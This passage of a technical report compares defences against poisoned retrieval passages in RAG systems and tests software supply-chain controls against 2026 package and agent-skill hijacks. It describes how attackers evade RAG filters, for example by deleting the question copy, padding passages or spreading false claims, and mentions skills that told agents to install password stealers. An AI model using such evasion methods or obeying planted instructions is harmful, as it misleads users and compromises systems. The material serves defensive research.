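The two sets of results are not comparable, because FilterRAG had an easier test. The researchers gave it two poisoned and two clean passages for each question and passed two on to the answering model, so a perfect filter always had enough clean text left. FilterRAG's cutoff also needs careful tuning. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced attack success from 9% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62% because the filter threw out clean passages too. The ML-FilterRAG variant combines Freq-Density with other measurements and lost less accuracy, but it needs poisoned training examples. Both versions run the small model once for every retrieved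 passage, and Edemacu and colleagues left measuring the added computation to later work.

TRIS retrieved 50 passages per question, five of them written by the attacker. Most of the protection came from the second check, which alone cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. The first two checks together add about 12 milliseconds per question. Running the third check every time added 16 to 19 seconds in live tests, which is too long for most chat assistants.

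When TRIS retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering being unreliable with so few passages. But the attack also planted five documents per question, which would have left TRIS hardly any clean passages to keep.

### Answering from separate passages

A defence can also limit the damage without identifying the poisoned passage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer the question once for each group. A poisoned passage can therefore affect only its own group's answer.

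Simple vote counting can miss agreement between answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing but are worded differently. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords that enough answers share, and the model uses them to write the final reply without being given the passages again. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next word.

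A simple vote shows how far this can go. Suppose the system retrieves five passages (k = 5), answers from each one separately, and every clean passage contains the right answer:

| Poisoned passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

If a system retrieves five passages and takes a majority vote among the answers from each, one poisoned passage loses four to one, but three win. PoisonedRAG comes close to filling all five places with poisoned passages, which would leave no clean answers to count. In practice, the attacker may need fewer than three, because not every clean passage contains the answer. If only one of the four clean passages did, a single poisoned passage would tie with it.

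Keeping the groups separate makes a certified guarantee possible. This is a proof that, if at most k′ of the retrieved passages are malicious, the quality of the answer to a particular question will not fall below a threshold τ, whatever the attacker writes. Formally, M(r′, a) ≥ τ, where M scores a response against the correct answer a, and r′ is any response the defended system could give under such an attack. If M is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that no attack within the limit can make the answer wrong. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the whole defence. The guarantee is possible only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones.

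Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Its answers to 38% of the questions were certified. The other answers had no such proof, though a particular attack on them might still fail. RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

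Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for agreement before any answer exists. A separate encoder model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the software records how much each passage shifts the encoder's internal vector. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the subject that all the passages share. What remains for passage i is a vector zᵢ, and the software finds the geometric median of these vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to them:

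c = argmin over x of Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

RAGSentinel removes passages that lie far from the geometric median or from their nearest neighbours, then gives the answering model at most half of the original passages (rounded up). A few extreme values can pull an average a long way, but they have a limited effect on the geometric median if they make up less than half of the total.

RAGSentinel also has a theorem guaranteeing that it selects only clean passages if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, the clean passages' vectors lie close together, and the poisoned passages' vectors lie far enough from them. Nobody can check in advance whether an attacker's text will meet the last condition, so this guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's, which holds for any text.

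Quan and colleagues compared the two defences with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. These are the results for the small model Mistral-7B, with the study's average times.

| Question set | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 40% | 71% | 0.49 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 11% | 64% | 3.15 |
| Natural Questions | RAGSentinel | 4% | 69% | 0.99 |
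| HotpotQA | None | 60% | 73% | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | RobustRAG | 30% | 57% | 3.62 |
| HotpotQA | RAGSentinel | 9% | 68% | 1.16 |
| MS MARCO | None | 34% | 82% | 0.48 |
| MS MARCO | RobustRAG | 3% | 87% | 2.44 |
| MS MARCO | RAGSentinel | 5% | 82% | 0.85 |

RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, where a question often requires facts from two passages, which RobustRAG may have put in different groups. RAGSentinel avoids this problem by giving the surviving passages to the model together. But its accuracy losses were larger with Llama-3.1-8B. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. RAGSentinel also roughly doubled the time per question, an increase that Quan and colleagues call negligible.

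Results for a rival defence depend heavily on its settings. In the first test by Bin Munir and colleagues, RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. In a second test, after they adjusted one threshold, it answered 67% correctly and attacks succeeded 3% of the time, better than TRIS on both measures. The second test had only 30 questions and used a simplified version of RobustRAG, but it suggests that tuning RobustRAG might also have changed the results in the table above.

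### Tracing a false answer

Once someone doubts an answer, the company needs to find the document it came from. RAGForensics, one of the two tracing methods in the survey, starts from an answer known to be wrong and has a language model judge which retrieved passages caused it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, work in the other direction. Their method, TRACE, examines the retrieved passages before the model answers and tries to identify the answer that an attacker wants. For each token in a passage, it measures how strongly a small change would affect the model's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:". If xᵢ is the token's vector, x the vectors of the whole text and y that phrase, the influence is the size of the gradient:

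Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

TRACE picks the most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If it picks the same term in several passages, it repeats the measurement with that term in place of the fixed phrase. It raises an alarm if influential terms again recur across passages. An investigator can then read the passages containing those terms and use the provenance records to find out who added the passages.

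In tests with five poisoned documents per question, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all of the six models. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and over 70% of the time on HotpotQA. On Llama-3.1-8B it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about 9 for RAGForensics. TRACE doesn't change the model's answer, so it has no attack success rate. It needs access to the model's weights to calculate gradients.

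TRACE's main weakness is false alarms. With a more balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 13% of clean questions. At those rates, if attackers targeted 10 of 10,000 questions, TRACE would catch about nine and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Clean documents that agree with each other can look like a coordinated attack. On 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen, and it is not designed to catch an attacker who plants a single document.

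### When the attacker knows the defence

Each PoisonedRAG passage starts with a copy of the question, which makes it easy to spot, and many published results rely on this. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted only that copy from the attack's Natural Questions passages. The search still returned 93% of them, but RAGuard, a filter that measures how predictable a passage's text is and how closely it resembles the question, missed 76% of them, up from 19%.

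The first stage of another filter, TrustRAG, did much better, missing only 7%. However, its miss rate on poisoned medical passages rose from zero to 83% when the researchers padded them to a normal length with shuffled words. Each test used only 40 questions and one small embedding model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, at least eight used passages containing the question, and 12 did not report how many clean passages the filter wrongly removed.

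Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS against attackers who reworded the question. On Natural Questions, the reworded attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model used for search succeeded 53% of the time against the first two checks.

FilterRAG is vulnerable because its Freq-Density score divides by the number of different words in the passage. An attacker can lower the score by adding unrelated words, as long as the passage still ranks highly. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a high success rate against FilterRAG with an attack that avoids dense keywords by spreading the false claim over several ordinary-looking passages. Combining defences helps, but *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that attackers who adapted to a combination could regain some of their success. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026),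 the first of three defence layers failed against the weakest adaptive attacker its designers could build.

RAGSentinel did better in its own tests, where attackers who knew the method raised their success rate on HotpotQA only from 8% to 11%, but these attackers could not use its encoder. The default encoder is a public model, so a real attacker could guess which one a company uses and practise on a copy. Quan and colleagues leave that case open. RobustRAG's proof covers attackers with full knowledge of the defence, but only for the questions it certifies.

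### A true answer in one document, a false one in good prose

Methods that look for agreement also fail when most of the honest documents are wrong. Suppose the company raises its taxi limit and one new page gives the new figure, but four older pages still give the old one. A vote returns the old limit even with no attacker, and RAGSentinel might discard the new page as an outlier. Xiang and colleagues use web search as their main example, where many independent sites may give the same fact and an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results, but a company may have only one page on a subject. Even on the web, an attacker can outnumber honest sources on topics that few of them cover, as the dispute over the Pravda network showed.

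Well-written false text is also hard for filters to catch. Kumar and Sahaym tested a standard check for unnatural wording, which missed all of PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages, whether or not they included a copy of the question. *InceptionRAG* succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions and 90% of HotpotQA questions against an undefended system, with only two of the ten retrieved passages poisoned.

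TRIS's third check assesses a passage's claims, but it depends on what the model already knows. It reached no verdict on any of ten questions about events after the model's training, and it would probably reach none on a private fact such as a reimbursement limit. The check also lets through passages with evidence of a legitimate update. An attacker could exploit this with an invented correction like those in ToxicRAG, though Bin Munir and colleagues did not test that.

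Most defences in the survey are designed for an attacker who has chosen particular questions in advance. Only two of the 56 defence papers deal with broader targets, and both mainly protect private data. A company therefore has little tested protection against someone who wants to change every answer about a subject.

For facts such as reimbursement limits and suppliers' bank details, a company can name one controlled record as the only source instead of counting how many documents agree. Someone still has to confirm each change before it goes in, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

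## Signatures, build records and component lists, tested against the incidents

Software engineers can check who published a file and whether it has changed since, but few companies can do this for every page of a staff wiki. Staying on an exact version and waiting a few days before installing a new one would have protected most users from the package hijacks of 2026. Signatures and build records gave less protection, because in several attacks they correctly identified a malicious release as the output of the real project's pipeline.

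### Pinning and waiting

When a developer pins a dependency to a content hash, the installer rejects any download that doesn't match it. A match proves only that the file is the one the developer chose earlier, which may itself have been malicious. A company that first installed LiteLLM during the March attack and pinned that download would have pinned the malware.

Pinning to a version tag is weaker, as users of tj-actions found. Two more pipeline steps, from the organisation actions-cool, went offline in May 2026 because they contained code that stole credentials. SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks* reports that they came back on 16 September with the malicious code still in place. Any pipeline that referred to them by tag ran that code again, many probably within a day.

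A pinned project also misses improvements until somebody updates the pin, and most teams leave that job to a tool. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it. A firewall GitHub announced in October can block brand-new npm packages at installation, including those a coding agent fetches. A spokesperson quoted in Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) said that companies can set their own delay and that the firewall takes release dates from the package's metadata. The delay therefore depends on those dates being accurate.

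Waiting one day before installing would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM, Cline and agent-framework releases, none of which stayed up for more than about eight hours. People who install updates immediately are exposed to even much shorter attacks. According to Microsoft, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft shortens NuGet API key lifetime to improve supply chain security* (2026), a hijacked release of the developer tool NX Console had 6,000 activations in the 36 minutes before its removal. Waiting helps less where fewer people are looking for malware. The poisoned Paperclip skills, for example, stayed on skills.sh for three weeks.

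### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing removes the kind of long-lived token that attackers used against LiteLLM in March and against Cline. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository and pipeline file may publish the package. When that pipeline runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token containing the repository's details. The registry checks the signature, compares the details with the maintainer's settings and returns a publishing token that expires within minutes. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains that an attacker who knows everything in the identity token still can't forge it without the signing key. PyPI introduced the method in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025.

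An attacker who can run code inside the pipeline may still steal the short-lived token and use it at once. Boris Cipot of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that recent attackers do this, acting as the trusted build system instead of stealing passwords for later.

npm also keeps accepting ordinary tokens after a maintainer adopts trusted publishing, unless the maintainer chooses a setting that disallows them (npm, *Trusted publishers*). Cline's attacker got in with a leftover token of this kind. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), npm aims to stop letting tokens that skip two-factor login publish directly, starting in January 2027. Microsoft has taken a smaller step by cutting the lifetime of new publishing keys on NuGet, its registry for .NET developers, from 365 days to 30.

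Since May 2026, npm maintainers have also been able to use staged publishing, in which the pipeline submits a new version and a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that the maintainer can approve a version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. The pipeline's own token can't give the approval, so staged publishing would block many attacks that use stolen pipeline credentials, provided the maintainer notices a release that nobody planned.

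Adoption is far from complete. PyPI's review of 2025 reported that more than 20% of that year's file uploads came through trusted publishers, and that 17% of uploads included an attestation. For npm, *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, by the package-scoring company Commit, gives a rough figure for 2026. It covers only 27 heavily downloaded packages and dates npm's trusted publishing feature to 2023, two years too early.

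Commit also claims that trusted publishing is the best defence against attacks like the one in March 2026 on Axios, a popular JavaScript package, because there would be no token to steal. But the attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session, and Adventures in Nodeland, a programming blog, argues that the pipeline would therefore have signed the malicious release as the maintainer's own. Commit's argument holds only if the thief has a publishing token but can't change the project's code on GitHub.

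### The npm flaw of October 2026

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security described a way to publish somebody else's npm package without stealing anything. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository by its address (owner name and project name). GitHub's identity token also includes a permanent number for each repository, but npm did not check it. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could create a new one at the old address, add a pipeline file with the right name and receive permission to publish.

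Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). The researchers carried out the whole attack, but only on their own package and repositories. They don't know whether anyone else has used it.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that the flaw affected only settings that had never produced a release, because npm started checking the permanent number after the first successful release. A maintainer could easily have such a setting, for example by configuring trusted publishing but continuing to use an old token.

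Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October, GitHub announced that an unused setting now expires after 48 hours and that the first successful release exempts it from expiry. npm's documentation adds that this release binds the setting to the repository's "immutable identity". GitHub already knew about the underlying problem in April, when it announced permanent numbers in the tokens that pipelines use to log in to cloud services, because the new owner of a recycled name could otherwise get the old owner's access (GitHub, 2026). Bloom says that npm's trusted publishing for GitLab, a rival code host, has the same weakness.

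A hijacked release would have carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Bloom advises users to check that an attestation names the repository they expect. But the attacker's repository would have the project's former address, so users would notice the problem only if they knew the project had moved.

### What a build record proves

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It grades how far a user can rely on a build record. At level 1 the record exists, but the developer could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so any later change breaks the signature. At level 3 the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious step can't forge the record. Level 3 addresses the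 kind of build-time tampering that hit SolarWinds.

PyPI now makes these records easier to read. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes two kinds of attestation. One identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file, and the other links the file to its source commit and build instructions. PyPI warns users when a project stops providing attestations, or when a release comes from a different repository than the previous one. LiteLLM's malicious release came from a lookalike repository and might have triggered such a warning in October, but PyPI didn't add the tab until November. A missing attestation proves little by itself, since many older releases have none.

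A valid attestation can also accompany malware. On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to attack @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, a tool server on npm. The attacker, who could already change the project's code, altered the release pipeline so that any change to the main branch would start it, and 14 minutes later so that it could publish without a person involved. GitHub then built the malicious version, and npm accepted it with an accurate attestation. It was the newest version for about 35 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes CloudSEK, which investigated the attack: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The public log still records the attacker's commit, which helps investigators. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes what starts a release pipeline.

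The same thing happened on a much larger scale on 4 August, when an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript package with about 127 million downloads a week. The malicious versions carried valid attestations, and a new form of the Shai-Hulud worm spread from them. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an opinion column, puts the total at more than 1,280 packages. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* reports 1,136 verified malicious versions of 384 packages, counted while the worm was still spreading, so the column's figure may refer to versions rather than packages.

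The column is right that, in keyv's case, the build records worked perfectly and the attack succeeded anyway. But Endor Labs found that the worm then spread mostly through stolen npm tokens, and those later releases had no attestation. An installer that refused unattested versions of packages that normally have attestations would have blocked some of the later spread.

Maintainers can also configure trusted publishing too loosely. *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, a post on the developer blog Arrange Act Assert, explains that npm's default check covers the repository and the pipeline file's name but not the branch (a separate line of work within the repository). Anyone who could create a branch could add a file with the expected name and publish from there. npm also lets maintainers require a GitHub "environment", which they can restrict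 to chosen branches. In another case, Open Source For You's *GitHub Trusted Publishing Bypassed In Red Hat npm Attack* reports that one stolen developer account was enough to put malware into 96 versions of 32 Red Hat packages.

### Signatures on models

A traditional signature depends on a key that the publisher must keep secret for years. HashiCorp had to replace such a key after the Codecov breach. Sigstore, a free signing service that both npm and PyPI use for attestations, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account or a build pipeline, and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. Sigstore enters each signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. A user can then check which identity signed a file, and a publisher can look for signatures under its identity that it did not make.

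OpenSSF's model-signing standard, released in 2025, is designed for AI models, which often consist of many files. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes. If any of these files is replaced, verification fails. Publishers can sign with a Sigstore identity or their own key. Nvidia has signed the models in its catalogue since 2025.

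A signature would help against an imitation like PoisonGPT, because the uploader could not have signed as EleutherAI. But the user has to know whose signature to expect. People who run models at home often download a volunteer's smaller GGUF version of a laboratory's model. The conversion changes the file, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches it. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that gives little assurance to a user who has never heard of them.

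### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, and may record where each model came from, which model it was adapted from and what data it was trained on. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for such lists, have fields for models and datasets.

A component list does not stop an installation, but it can help a company find out within minutes afterwards whether it runs LiteLLM 1.82.7, perhaps because an agent framework brought it in. A list that covers models could also show which products use a model file newly found to be poisoned. These lists can include only what their makers knew about or a tool detected. A list would have shown AIR's experimental skill with its correct hash, but would probably have omitted the web page that gave the agent its real instructions.

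### The controls against five incidents

In the table, a control "stops" an attack if applying it beforehand would have kept a user from receiving the malicious file or a publisher from releasing it. LiteLLM has two rows because its attackers used different routes in March and October. "Earlier pin" means pinning a clean version before the attack.

| Incident | Would have stopped it | Would have shortened or limited it | Would have certified the malicious file | Conjecture |
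|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Earlier pin; three-day wait | Component list | A hash pin made that day | Trusted publishing might have stopped it |
| LiteLLM, October | Earlier pin; three-day wait | Component list | Trusted publishing and signing; the build record named the wrong repository | A repository warning might have alerted users |
| agent-framework | Earlier pin; three-day wait | Component list | Unknown | Any effect of publishing controls |
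| Cline | Earlier pin; three-day wait; disallowing tokens | Component list | None; the usual attestation was missing | The attacker might have found another way to publish |
| ClawHavoc | Accepting only approved publishers | Three-day wait; component list | A hash pin or the uploader's signature | How many users a wait would have saved |
| GGUF models | Accepting only approved publishers | Pinning; a wait that restarts at each change | A hash pin or the uploader's signature | Whether users would have checked the signer |

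The entries for pinning and waiting in the first four rows follow from the known dates. Trusted publishing is harder to judge. In March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM's malicious versions five days after the altered Trivy release, and a token that expired within minutes would have been useless by then. But they had malicious code running in LiteLLM's pipeline and might have used such a token there before it expired.

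It is unclear whether trusted publishing would have helped agent-framework, because the reports covered by Help Net Security don't explain how the attacker got in. Trusted publishing with tokens disallowed would have blocked the use of a stored token. But if the attacker used an employee's account with control of the pipeline, the same system might have signed the malware.

Cline is the clearest case for stricter publishing rules, because npm's setting would have rejected the leftover token. Two later changes might also have helped. Since June 2026, GitHub has limited less trusted pipeline jobs' ability to alter the cache they share with other jobs, and that cache was the suspected route to Cline's publishing tokens. npm 12 runs a package's installation scripts only if the user approves them, and the malicious Cline release used such a script to install OpenClaw. The script block would not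 have stopped the dforge-mcp malware, which ran only when someone started the tool server.

ClawHavoc's skills were malicious from their first version, so there was no clean version to pin. A three-day wait before installing would have helped with the skills that moderators removed quickly, but some were still available after five days. Pinning would have only partly protected users of Mir2k's GGUF models, and a wait counted from the first upload might have ended just before the malicious template was added.

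In the last two rows, the list of approved publishers would provide the protection, and a signature would only make the list harder to evade. A valid signature on a ClawHavoc skill would have confirmed that it came from hightower6eu and hadn't been altered since, but the skill would still have contained the instruction to install a password stealer. Hashes and attestations also establish only where a file came from or whether it changed, not whether an agent should follow the instructions in it.

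### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Severe incidents include any that could put malicious code into the product or onto users' systems. The Act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel for security updates.

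A manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of such an event to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Both go through a common platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report on an incident is due within a month of the notification, and the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

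LiteLLM's October hijack and the agent-framework attack both came after this duty began, and both resemble the example in the preamble. It is less certain that either company had to report. The Act does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, and whether it covers a free package may depend on how the maker earns money from it. It would usually not cover a hobbyist's free skill or a knowledge base that a company builds for its own staff.

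The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take care when choosing third-party components and draw up a machine-readable list of at least the product's top-level dependencies, though they need not publish it. A list that stopped at the top level would miss LiteLLM in any product that included it only through another package.

Official guidance in the United States is mostly voluntary. In 2024, NIST, the federal standards agency, published SP 800-218A, which adds practices for AI models to its general advice on secure software development. The added practices include checking the origin and integrity of models and training data. In May 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries recommended hashes, signatures and provenance records for the data that AI systems use. Their guidance covers the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated.

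CISA also proposed in August 2025 that every component in a software bill of materials should have a hash. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the rule requiring federal agencies to collect a standard security declaration from software suppliers, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have published a shared vision for AI component lists, but it does not bind any company.
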